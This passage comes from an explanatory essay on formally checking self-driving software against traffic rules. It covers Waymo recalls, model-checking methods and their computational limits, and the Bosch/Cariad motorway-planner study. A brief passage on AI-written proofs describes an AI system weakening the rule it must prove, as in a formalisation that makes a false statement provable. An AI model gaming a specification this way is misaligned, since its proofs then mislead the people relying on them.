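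To account for things that nobody has listed, the model can include an "unknown object" that may appear anywhere, and the engineer can require the car to do something safe when it does. The right response depends on where the car is. Stopping is the obvious choice, but Dutch law forbids drivers to block a junction or stand still on a railway crossing. It is harder to allow for unknown meanings, as when an officer waves and the camera correctly reports a person but the software does not recognise the wave as a signal.

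Prakken describes traffic as a relatively simple, closed and predictable world compared with other areas of law, which explains why legislators were able to write concrete rules for it. If the law distinguishes only a modest number of situations, an engineer can list most of them beforehand, which would count against Prakken's conclusion, at least for cars. But a car's camera may encounter far more variation than the legislators had to consider. Prakken adds that a car must also interpret gestures and eye contact, and adjust its speed to the type of street and to unusual weather. These inputs have no short list of possible values.

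Prakken's alternatives to model checking face the same difficulty. A car that reasons about the law at run time also needs a representation of police officers, and Prakken notes that rule-based techniques cannot recognise an exception unless someone has programmed it specifically. A trained car may respond sensibly to something new, but no one can guarantee this in advance. Missing concepts are a problem for designers of autonomous systems generally, but only with model checking might a proof lead people to overlook them.

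### Restricting where the car drives

A company can restrict the environment instead of extending the environment model, by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. The British specification PAS 1883 describes such a domain by its scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, as Lippert and Winner explain in *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*. Scenery means everything that does not move, such as lanes, kerbs and traffic lights.

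A company has the most control over scenery. If it keeps its cars off roads with level crossings, the environment model can omit trains. It can suspend the service in fog if it notices the fog in time. It has the least control over other road users, because a police officer or a funeral procession can appear on almost any street.

Lippert and Winner go further and restrict the car to particular routes, since turning left, turning right and driving straight on at the same junction require different abilities. They use a map that divides the roads into stretches where the legal requirements stay the same. For each stretch, the map records the speed limit, the conditions for crossing the boundaries, who has priority, and whether overtaking is lawful. On a right turn at a T-junction in Darmstadt, for example, the limit is 30 km/h, and the car must stop at the sign before entering and give priority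 to motor vehicles and cyclists from two directions. A car may use a stretch only if its proven abilities match the requirements.

Lippert and Winner expect these proofs to come from tests, but a model checker could presumably supply some of them. Each check would need only a small environment model, with the traffic that can occur on that stretch. The legal demands are not enough to build this model, because two junctions with the same priority rule may differ in how fast other vehicles approach and whether a wall hides them.

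Companies sometimes change operating domains in response to failures. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody in it, detected possibly impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. As an interim measure, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions make a car less likely to meet a flood, but an engineer still could not safely remove floods from the environment model.

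A proof for a restricted domain also assumes that the car stays inside it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if a police diversion sends a driverless taxi onto a highway where it is not allowed to go. The car would have to either disobey the officer or leave its domain, and a check confined to ordinary roads would not cover the highway driving.

### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

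The cause was a conflict between two sensible behaviours, waiting for school buses and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most cars in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

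This was not an event for which the software lacked a concept. It had buses, lights and stop arms. The relevant property is short:

always ( (stopped for a school bus and signals active) → (stationary, weak until the signals end) )

Checking the decision-making software against this property should have revealed the fault, provided the model let the prediction component report "in the way" at any moment. The counterexample would have been a run in which the bus stops, the car stops, the component reports that the car is in the way, and the car drives on. The input needs this freedom because the fault appeared only with the new predictions, although the priority feature was older than the September release. If an engineer had modelled the old predictions accurately, the software might have passed the check, but that result would no longer have applied after the next update.

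The fault was also hard to find by driving. NHTSA put Waymo's mileage in October 2025 at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the 12 citations in 50 days amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. There were presumably more breaches, as the police do not see all of them.

Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after it, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta another six. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot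 Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit. This is the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

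A proof that the car never passes a bus while it believes the signals are active would still have held in this incident, because the assistant's answer led the car to believe wrongly that they were inactive. To find the problem off-line, the engineer has to model the assistant as part of the environment and allow for wrong answers. The car then fails the check unless its cameras can override the answer or it asks again. Either remedy would probably reduce such breaches without eliminating them, so a probabilistic check would be more useful here than one that only passes or fails the car.

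### Closed lanes and police officers

Waymo's trouble with closed motorway lanes is harder to assign to a single cause. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or to both.

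A check of the decisions could find a wrong priority if the environment model included a closed lane and another hazard at the same time, but it could not find a failure to recognise cones. To cover that failure, the engineer would have had to model the camera missing a construction zone, and then show that something else, such as a list of planned closures, would keep the car out. Waymo's remedy included better recognition and operational changes to identify planned construction zones.

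By the end of June, all the affected cars had the new software. In November, however, Waymo recalled its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles because cars had again entered closed lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In 2017, Prakken had singled out directions from police officers as one of several difficult situations.

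Earlier that month, California had barred the cars from its freeways. One of the incidents behind the ban involved a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or hold back all traffic so that workers can clear the road ahead. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo car approached such a break on Interstate 280 on 6 November and edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars until officers closed it.

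An environment model with police cars, flashing lights and stopped traffic could still miss this situation, because officers give the instruction by how they position their patrol cars. A planner without that concept would treat the opening as free road. But Potter describes traffic breaks as routine, and Hogan says anyone who drives on California's freeways for long enough will meet one. An engineer who had asked the highway patrol how it directs traffic could have included one in the model.

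## Running the check and what it costs

Once an engineer has a property in temporal logic and models of the car and its surroundings, the check itself runs without further human judgement. Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper described the standard method in 1986:

1. Combine the car and its surroundings into one transition system.
2. Negate the property, so that it describes the runs that break the rule, and turn the negation into an automaton that reads a run state by state and accepts exactly those runs.
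3. Search for a run that the transition system allows and the automaton accepts.

Any such run is a counterexample. If a complete search finds none, the property holds.

### A stop line with 16 states

Suppose that a car can be approaching a stop line, looking, ready to go, or in the junction. The gap in the traffic is open or closed, and one road user is crossing or not. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The way is clear if the gap is open and nobody is crossing. The car follows these instructions, one per time step:

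- Approaching: drive up to the line and look.
- Looking: if the way is clear, get ready. Otherwise keep looking.
- Ready: enter the junction.
- In the junction: drive on towards another junction of the same kind.

The gap and the road user may change at every step, so each state has four successors and the system has 64 steps. The rule is that the car must not move off unless the way is clear:

always ( (ready and way not clear) → next (not in the junction) )

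Its negation describes the runs in which the car does so at least once:

eventually ( ready and way not clear and next (in the junction) )

The automaton for the negation needs three states, which I will call idle, alert and broken.

The automaton starts idle and becomes alert when it reads a state in which the car is ready and the way is not clear. If the car is in the junction in the next state, the automaton moves to broken and stays there. Otherwise, it becomes idle or alert depending only on the new state.

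The checker now searches pairs, each made up of a state of the road and a state of the automaton. There are at most 48 of them. It begins with the four approaching states, follows every step, and keeps a list of the pairs it has already visited so that it never explores one twice. On the third step it reaches broken and prints the run that led there:

| Step | Car | Gap | Road user | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
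| 0 | approaching | open | not crossing | idle |
| 1 | looking | open | not crossing | idle |
| 2 | ready | closed | not crossing | alert |
| 3 | in the junction | closed | not crossing | broken |

The car's observation was correct, but the gap closed before the car moved. The agent program by Alves and colleagues had a similar defect, because after waiting for a gap it relied on an earlier observation of the crossing. The repair is to change the third instruction so that the car enters the junction if the way is still clear and otherwise goes back to looking.

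The second search visits 16 pairs, 13 of them idle and 3 alert, and follows all 64 steps without reaching broken. A longer run could only return to pairs already visited, so the proof covers runs of any length. It applies only to the moment the car moves off. Whether an open gap lasts until the car is across depends on what the model assumes about other drivers.

The repair also has a drawback. Suppose the engineer wants the car to get across at some point:

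always ( looking → eventually (in the junction) )

and assumes that the way is clear again and again. A run that breaks this property goes on forever, so no single bad state gives it away. The checker has to find a loop that the car can repeat endlessly without entering the junction. The original car passes, because it enters after any clear look. The repaired car fails on a loop of two states. It looks while the way is clear, the way is blocked when it is ready, and it goes back to looking. The way is clear at every other step, as the assumption demands, and the car still waits forever.

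The loop disappears under the stronger assumption that, again and again, the way stays clear for two steps in a row. That assumption may be false on a busy road at rush hour, where a car that waits indefinitely may be breaking the law against impeding traffic.

### State explosion

Each further road user in this model adds a yes-or-no variable and doubles the number of states. With 20 road users there are 4 × 2 × 2²⁰ = 8,388,608 states. A computer can easily store that many, but the number of steps between states grows faster. If every road user can start or stop crossing at any moment, each state has about two million successors, which makes about 1.8 × 10¹³ steps in total. A program that followed a million steps per second would take about 200 days.

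Vehicles add more states than pedestrians because they must be modelled in more detail. A car on a three-lane road that can be at 100 positions along each lane and travel at 30 different speeds has 9,000 possible states. Four such cars have 9,000⁴, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵, combined states. A checker that visited a million of these per second would need more than 200 years to visit them all, and storing one bit for each would take about 800 terabytes.

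Checking every run separately would be worse still, because the number of runs can grow much faster than the graph they are drawn from. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) describes a road by where the car is relative to each other road user (in front, behind, left or right) and by whether it is on a pedestrian crossing. For a scene with one other road user and a crossing, the paper lists every manoeuvre possible within four seconds. There were 139 with time steps of one second and 75,441 with steps of half a second, although the underlying graph grew only from 35 nodes to 63.

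They checked manoeuvres one at a time, at about 24 milliseconds each, so checking the longer list would take half an hour for four seconds of driving. They did this so they could rank the manoeuvres by cost and use the check with other planners. A checker that only had to determine whether any manoeuvre breaks a rule could search the 63 nodes directly.

### Shrinking the search

Engineers have several remedies for state explosion, and each gives up something different.

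A symbolic checker stores a formula that is true of exactly the states it has reached, instead of listing them. With 20 road users, "somebody is crossing" covers 1,048,575 combinations of who is crossing and who isn't. A decision diagram, which is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, can represent them all with 20 questions. It asks whether the first road user is crossing, then, if not, whether the second is, and so on. The checker's result is as exact as that of a state-by-state search.

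The engineer loses any reliable idea of how long the search will take, partly because the size of the diagram can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Suppose the model has two variables for each of the 20 people, one for whether they are crossing and one for whether the camera reports it. The checker needs the set of states in which all the reports are correct. If each person's two variables are adjacent in the diagram, it has 62 nodes. If all the crossing variables come before all the report variables, it has 3,145,727, because the diagram has to record who is crossing for all 20 people before it reaches the first report. Programs can look for a good order automatically, but some sets have no compact diagram in any order.

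Bounded checking looks for violations only up to a fixed number of steps, k. The checker writes out the first k steps as one long formula,

start(s₀) and step(s₀, s₁) and … and step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) and (a violation among these states)

and runs a satisfiability check on it. This is often much faster, but the result says nothing about step k + 1. In the stop-line example, the faulty car would pass with a bound of two steps and fail with a bound of three.

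Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner (2020), in *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking*, had to bound the search when they checked a vehicle control system with BMW. The system switches to a fallback mode when a component, connection or power supply fails, and the requirements came from a safety standard instead of traffic law. The model had 69 state variables. Symbolic checking ran out of memory on some combinations of failures, and the team stopped it after hours on others. With a bound of 70 steps, 40 processor cores checked all 1,806 cases of single and double failure in about 30 hours.

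Each step stood for 10 milliseconds, so the check covered 0.7 seconds of operation. The team thought a bound was acceptable because the system settles down soon after a failure, and 0.7 seconds may well be enough for such a system. The same number of 10-millisecond steps would be useless for checking a rule about overtaking. A bounded check fully proves a prohibition only if the bound is long enough to cover every reachable state. Three steps are enough for the repaired car at the stop line, but the number needed is hard to compute for large systems. Fritzsch and colleagues estimated their bound from the system's behaviour and acknowledge that their results may therefore be unsound.

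The four-second horizon in the manoeuvre study has the same weakness. The rules forbid overtaking on the right outside congested traffic, but a car could do so undetected by splitting the manoeuvre across two plans. It could lawfully move into the right-hand lane in the first, then pass and move back in the second, which starts with the car already beside the other vehicle. Esterle and colleagues point this out and suggest including past states in the check.

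Abstraction merges states that differ only in ways that seem irrelevant to the rule. At the stop line, the rule depends only on whether anybody is crossing, so a single variable can replace the 20 road users. This cuts the model from more than eight million states back to 16 without losing anything needed to check this rule.

A model usually loses some detail. In the manoeuvre study, a vehicle described as to the right of the car could be 30 metres ahead or behind, and the model doesn't include speeds. It therefore cannot express the rule against overtaking a vehicle that is slowing down at a pedestrian crossing. Esterle and colleagues instead forbid overtaking any vehicle immediately before a crossing. This stricter rule ensures that the car obeys the real one, but also rejects some lawful manoeuvres.

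An abstract model may also allow runs that the detailed one does not, which leads to false alarms. If a counterexample is impossible in the detailed model, the engineer or the tool can restore the missing distinction and search again. This may take many rounds, each of which adds states.

The last remedy is to check the parts separately. The engineer checks each car on the assumption that the other three behave in a certain way, then checks that they do. This involves roughly 4 × 9,000 = 36,000 states, plus any that the assumptions add, instead of every combination of the four cars' states. Kamali and colleagues used a version of this for their platoons.

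An engineer has to find suitable assumptions, and combining the results can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment, and each must give way to the car on its right. For each car, an engineer can prove that it will get across if the car on its right does. Together, the four proofs seem to show that every car gets across, but in fact none of them moves. Such circular reasoning can be made safe for prohibitions, because each car's conduct at one step need only depend on what the others did earlier, but it does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen.

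### What the theory rules out

The temporal logic used so far is linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs. The time needed to check an LTL property grows in proportion to the number of states, but can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

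The length of the formula is rarely a problem in practice, because most traffic rules are short. Long lists of assumptions are more of a concern, because ten assumptions that each need a two-state automaton can produce a combined automaton with 1,024 states.

Another logic, CTL, can state that something is possible, for example that from every state there is some way for the car to get across. Checking it takes only polynomial time. *Model Checking CTL is Almost Always Inherently Sequential* (2011) proves that even with a single temporal operator, this is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time, and *On relating CTL to Datalog* concludes that efficient parallel algorithms are highly improbable. However, the same work notes that the complexity is much lower for a fixed formula, and an engineer can still check many properties in parallel, as Fritzsch and colleagues did on their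 40 cores.

The polynomial bound is also in terms of the number of states, not the length of the model's description, where 20 road users can be represented by 20 variables. Measured by that length, even deciding whether a bad state is reachable is PSPACE-complete, so no remedy for state explosion is likely to work on every model. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that a particular car is hard to check.

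Properties about what is possible raise a further difficulty. In the 16-state model it is always possible for the repaired car to get across, because the gap might open. But other drivers might also never leave a gap. Orna Kupferman, Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper therefore introduced module checking, which asks whether a property still holds however the environment restricts its own choices. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL* Module Checking* (2017) gives the costs, including those for CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL:

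| Logic | Model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| CTL | polynomial time | exponential time |
| CTL* | PSPACE-complete | doubly exponential time |

For a fixed formula, module checking again takes time polynomial in the size of the system. If the environment cannot see the system's whole state, however, the time becomes exponential in the size of the system too, even for CTL, according to *New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information* (2011). This is the case in traffic, since other drivers cannot see into the car's software. An engineer can avoid the longer running time by assuming that they can. The check then covers more environments than really exist, so it risks only false alarms.

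Most traffic rules can be checked without module checking. A prohibition has to hold in every run, and restricting the environment's choices only removes runs, so it cannot introduce a violation. The extra computation matters for permissions and for responsibility as the REINS project defines it, where an agent is responsible only if it could have brought about the opposite. Ordinary model checking might classify a car as able to stop in time merely because the driver behind could have left more room.

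The limits are stricter for continuous motion. A hybrid automaton combines discrete modes, such as braking and cruising, with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. Thomas Henzinger, Peter Kopke and colleagues showed in 1995 that reachability is undecidable for general hybrid automata, meaning that no program can determine for every such system whether it can reach a bad state. This remains true even if the only continuous quantities are clocks that the system can stop and restart. Reachability is decidable for timed automata, whose clocks always run.

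Undecidability means that no program can settle every case, but a proof about a particular car is still possible. Rizaldi and colleagues proved their safe-distance test correct for continuous motion, and Ishii did the same for an idealised controller, but in both cases people had to guide the proof. To get an automatic answer, an engineer can divide positions and speeds into a finite number of ranges, but must then make sure that nothing goes wrong within a range.

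### Compliance of business processes

Researchers on legal compliance have proved their own hardness results for a simpler kind of system, the procedures that companies follow. A process model consists of tasks that run in sequence, as alternatives or in parallel, and each task makes certain statements true or false. Each legal obligation has a requirement, a trigger and a deadline. Some obligations, such as sending a notice, must be met once before the deadline, while others, such as keeping data confidential, must be met continuously until then. A process is fully compliant if every execution meets every obligation.

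*Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest, 2020) reports that checking full compliance is coNP-complete in general. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method of ruling one out can take exponential time. The paper also gives a polynomial method for processes that have no loops and whose parts are properly nested, provided each element of an obligation is a single statement or its negation.

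The third restriction is essential. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest (2021), in *Proving Regulatory Compliance*, consider a single obligation that is in force throughout a process without loops. The problem is already coNP-complete if the obligation's requirement may be a formula that combines several statements. A process with 30 successive either-or choices, for example, has more than a billion executions, and a requirement that mentions all 30 results may fail in only one of them.

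Legal rules do combine conditions, as in the exceptions in Prakken's three lane rules, so a traffic code is one of the hard cases. But satisfiability solvers regularly handle large problems of the same theoretical difficulty, and few legal requirements mention 30 independent choices. The polynomial method is of little use for a car anyway, because it excludes loops and a car goes through the same situations repeatedly. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues exclude loops because a loop can give a process infinitely many executions. A model checker can handle loops as long as the number of states is finite, as it did at the stop line.

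### Expert labour and AI-written proofs

Checking a system often takes more human work than computer time. Fritzsch and colleagues first had to turn the specification into about 1,500 lines of model and 38 formulas. The specification did not settle whether two failures have to overlap to count as a double failure, so they had to decide. Formulas about whether a mode had ever been active took unacceptably long to check until someone replaced the past-time operator with an extra variable in the model. Only a person who knew the tool well would have thought of this. Fritzsch and colleagues describe an "immense effort" to model a complex system and warn that early mistakes can be costly.

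Proving things about actual program code used to require even more work. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines. Its verification took 20 person-years, according to *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). In that report, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries.

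EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proof work that took a few weeks and started from existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A small, separate program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, verified each one, so nobody needs to read them or trust Claude.

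The search in model checking was already automatic, so Claude's proofs mainly save labour in modelling the software. They concern the compiled program itself, so nobody has to build a model of it by hand. State explosion also matters less, because a proof can cover an enormous number of inputs without listing them.

The method could presumably extend to some traffic rules. An assertion is a statement in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches it, and an engineer could write one that fails if the car decides to enter a junction when the way is not clear. The proof would then show that no input sequence of sensor reports, up to a certain length, leads to that decision. It would apply to the real program rather than a model of it.

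The proofs assume a program that runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, whereas driving software usually consists of many programs running at once. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) lists threading and abnormal hardware behaviour among the risks that the proofs leave out. The restriction to one type of processor may not last. A week after Anthropic's report, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a proof covering a complete program on x86 processors, which are far more common. The proof came from a project that combines AI models with expert guidance.

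The larger obstacle is that somebody still has to state what to prove. Traffic law has no equivalent to the standard used in fuzz testing, where everybody agrees that a library should not crash. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the model become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the measurements support it.

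*SysMoBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models write formal models of real systems with between 175 and 5,360 lines of code. To test a formal model's accuracy, the benchmark cuts recordings of the real system into short pieces, each with a state, an action and the resulting state, and checks that the formal model gives the same result. *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (2026) reports that leading language models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged only about 46% on this test. They tended to describe the textbook version of a system instead of the system they were given. These results date from before July 2026, and newer language models may well do better.

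An AI system that writes both the rule and the proof can also make the proof easier by weakening the rule. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a test of programs that translate mathematics into formal language. The input was a deliberately false step, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct answer is 45). One program translated it with x as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never be met and the false statement becomes provable. People made the same kind of mistake when they wrote the formula for the Highway Code's rule 170 that let a car pass the check as long as it never looked.

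AI will therefore probably make the check easy to run well before it makes the normative model easy to build. The benefit may be greatest when software changes, since each release needs a new proof. A manufacturer could not repeat a proof for every update if each one took person-years, but it might if each took only weeks of computing, because the traffic rules would mostly stay the same between releases.

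## Reading proofs and counterexamples from an industrial motorway planner

Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, were developing Highway Pilot, a system that drives a car on motorways, and needed a check they could repeat whenever the software changed. König, Heinzemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* how they added model checking to this work. They checked part of the behaviour planner, which decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes and leaves the exact path to other programs. This part has more than 1,000 lines of C++ and decides whether the car should move to a faster lane.

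### From program code to a motorway

The planner's developers could change the code at any time, so a model built by hand would soon have been out of date. The verification team also could not rearrange the code to suit a checker. The team therefore wrote a program that extracts the planner's logic from the code and translates it, through an intermediate language, into the input format of the model checker nuXmv. The developers only had to add comments linking the planner's variables to those of the environment model, for example to identify agent.v as the car's own speed. Developers with no experience of model checking could keep these comments up to date for ordinary changes, though some larger changes needed a specialist. The method works for hand-written code like this but not yet for most learned planners.

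The environment model is a straight motorway with three lanes in one direction and a chosen number of other cars. Time advances in steps of one second. At each step, each of the other cars can take any whole-number acceleration from −8 to 6 m/s² and may begin a lane change. It first signals and then crosses, and it may abandon the change during either phase. The length of each phase can vary within set limits, so the model includes lane changes that are much more abrupt than most real ones.

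The other drivers may behave as rudely as they like, provided the planner's car can always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking immediately at up to 8 m/s². Without this restriction, another car could ram the planner's car, and every planner would fail.

In this model, the planner receives exact positions and speeds, and the car carries out the planner's decisions exactly. But the planner works with only up to three gaps, one in its own lane and one in each neighbouring lane, and for each gap it receives data only on the nearest car ahead and the nearest car behind. Both faults described below involve a car that is not included in this data.

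The team checked one property, which they called the absence of a "blamable crash":

always ( not (touching a car in front) )

### A braking car hidden behind the one in front

The first counterexample has seven states, one second apart. The planner's car ends up behind a car that is leaving the lane, with another car further ahead. In the last two states, their speeds in metres per second are:

| | Planner's car | Car leaving the lane | Car further ahead |
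|---|---|---|---|
| One second before the crash | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| At the crash | 11 | 19 | 0 |

One second before the crash, the car leaving the lane still overlaps it, so the planner counts it as the car in front. The car further ahead brakes as hard as the model allows, but the planner has no data on that car, because its data on the gap covers only the nearest one. The planner accelerates because the nearest car is pulling away. Assuming constant acceleration, the braking car covers 4 metres in that second and the planner's car covers 10, which full braking would have reduced to 5.

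König and colleagues conclude that the planner has to keep a distance that is sufficient in the worst case. A better camera would not have helped, since the sensors in the model are already perfect. Tracking two cars ahead, or any other fixed number, would not be enough either. They describe a row of cars in which the furthest is standing still and all the others swerve out of the lane. If the row is one car longer than the planner can track, the stationary car stays hidden.

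That distance is much longer than the safe distance in German law, which only has to cover emergency braking by the vehicle in front. In the earlier example of two cars with equal brakes at 108 km/h, a gap of 30 metres was enough because the leader also needed 56 metres to stop. If the leader instead swerves away and reveals a stationary car, the follower loses those 56 metres and must be about 86 metres from the stationary car to stop in time. A planner could therefore always keep the legal distance and still fail this check.

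### Two cars merging into the same lane

In the second counterexample, the planner's car is in the right lane and another car is in the left lane. The planner decides to move into the middle lane, switches on the indicator and waits two seconds before moving. The middle lane appears free the whole time. Meanwhile, the car in the left lane also starts to move into the middle. The planner's gaps extend only one lane to each side, so it has no data on that car either. When the planner's car moves over, the other car is just completing its lane change, and they collide.

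This fault is easier to repair. König and colleagues suggest letting the planner cancel a lane change more flexibly, or including in its gaps any car between the neighbouring lane and the next one. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could have found both faults, but with considerably more effort.

### How long the checks took

The companies set themselves time limits. A check that runs on every proposed change to the code should take no more than about two minutes, and an overnight check no more than about four hours. Before a release, five days or more might be acceptable. The average times for the real planner were as follows, and many of them are estimates:

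| Other cars | Bounded check | Unbounded check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to about 1 minute | 30 seconds (6 runs) |
| 2 | up to about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours (over 50 runs) |
| 3 | up to about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours (2 runs) |
| 4 | up to about 2 minutes | 5.7 days (1 run) |
| 5 | up to about 5 minutes | – |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes (2 runs) | – |

The bounded checks are fast enough for everyday use. The average times for unbounded checks understate how long these checks take, because they exclude runs that did not finish. With three or four other cars, unbounded checks often ran for days or weeks without a result, especially with earlier versions of the environment model. The figure of 5.7 days comes from a single run that finished.

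The real planner still contained faults, so the team expected every timed run to end in a counterexample, and these times don't show how long a proof would take. The unbounded times are how long nuXmv took to find a crash using methods that could also have proved there was none. A proof for a corrected version of the real planner might take more or less time. Small changes to the planner or the environment model could double or triple the running time, and nobody could tell during a run whether it would finish in a minute or in two weeks.

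It may be enough to model four other cars on this road. Adding more than two never revealed a new kind of fault, even in bounded checks with up to ten. The highest estimates within the project were that four or five would cover every relevant situation on a straight three-lane motorway. Junctions and slip roads would make the state explosion worse. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the work by splitting the code of driving controllers into parts and running bounded checks on them.

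### What "no blamable crash" leaves out

König and colleagues start from the requirement that driving software must be shown to drive safely and obey traffic rules before it goes into production cars. Their property covers only one aspect of safety. A planner that exceeded the speed limit or never left the fast lane would pass, provided it never touched a car in front. Tailgating might pass too, because if two cars travel at the same speed, brake equally hard and react instantly, the follower can stop in time from any distance.

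The checker classes a collision as "blamable" by comparing positions only, so the term is not a legal judgement. In the merging crash, König and colleagues consider the planner's car "at least partially to blame", though the other driver could perhaps have avoided the collision as well. The planner fails the check even though a court might well divide the liability.

The same tools can check other properties. *Artifact for "Towards Safe Autonomous Driving"* (2023), which Bosch, Cariad and the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler published, contains the toolchain, the environment model and a simplified planner of about 100 lines. An engineer could use it to check a traffic rule such as the ban on passing on the right outside congestion:

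always ( passing on the right → congestion )

The environment model already has the lanes, positions and speeds that this rule needs. Rules about speed limits or emergency lanes would require additions to the model.

Michaela Klauck, one of the study's co-authors at Bosch, has since worked on model checking for robots. Slides by Klauck (2025) list properties for a robot vacuum cleaner, for example that its highest probability of getting stuck stays below a threshold, and that it docks in less than five seconds once it is close to its dock. A motorway planner could have similar properties.

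### Replaying a counterexample

An engineer who receives a counterexample must check whether it is a false alarm. The Bosch and Cariad team converted each trace into a standard scenario format and replayed it in a simulator with the full driving software in place of the extracted model. The replay confirmed the fault for every counterexample they published.

Such a replay can expose mistakes in the extraction or in the simplified model of the car. But it cannot show that real drivers would behave as the trace requires, because the simulator makes the other cars repeat the trace. This matters for the merging crash, whose trace begins with the planner's car standing still on the motorway while the others approach at 126 km/h. One of them then slows to 14 km/h in four seconds before the planner's car hits it.

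Such a trace can reveal a real fault even if a manager finds it absurd. The planner ignores the far lane at any speed, and the strange numbers appear only because a checker returns any run that breaks the property, however unlikely. To get a more convincing example, the engineer can temporarily restrict the environment, for example to cars that start at 80 km/h or more and brake gently, and search again. If the fault still appears, it is harder to dismiss. If it does not, the engineer has learned something about when the fault matters, though the original trace may still be possible.

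nuXmv also kept returning essentially the same counterexample until somebody fixed the fault. König and colleagues obtained two different crashes from one version of the planner only because they had forbidden it to change lanes in one of the checks. One counterexample therefore gives no idea of how many other faults there are, and developers who cannot repair the first one immediately need some way to exclude it from the search.

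A single safe replay is a poor reason to discard a counterexample, and it is weaker evidence than a replay that ends in a crash. The trace gives positions only once per second, and the engineer can fill in the movement between them in many ways. One of these may lead to a crash even if the first one tried does not.

Unlike a counterexample, a proof provides no run to replay. After the team repaired both faults in the simplified planner, nuXmv proved that the planner never causes a blamable crash in the model, however long it drives. König and colleagues say it is currently unclear what such a proof means for the real system. The proof does not cover the real planner, which has more than ten times as much code.

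The proof depends on a model that engineers can only test. The Bosch and Cariad team used unbounded checks to prove that the other cars in their environment model never force the planner's car into a collision, and that the planner's gaps always contain the nearest cars. Engineers can also put a known fault back into the planner and see whether the checker finds it. The simplified planner allows this, since it can reproduce both crashes. If the checker misses the known fault, engineers should not trust its proof that there are no others.

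### Which way the model errs

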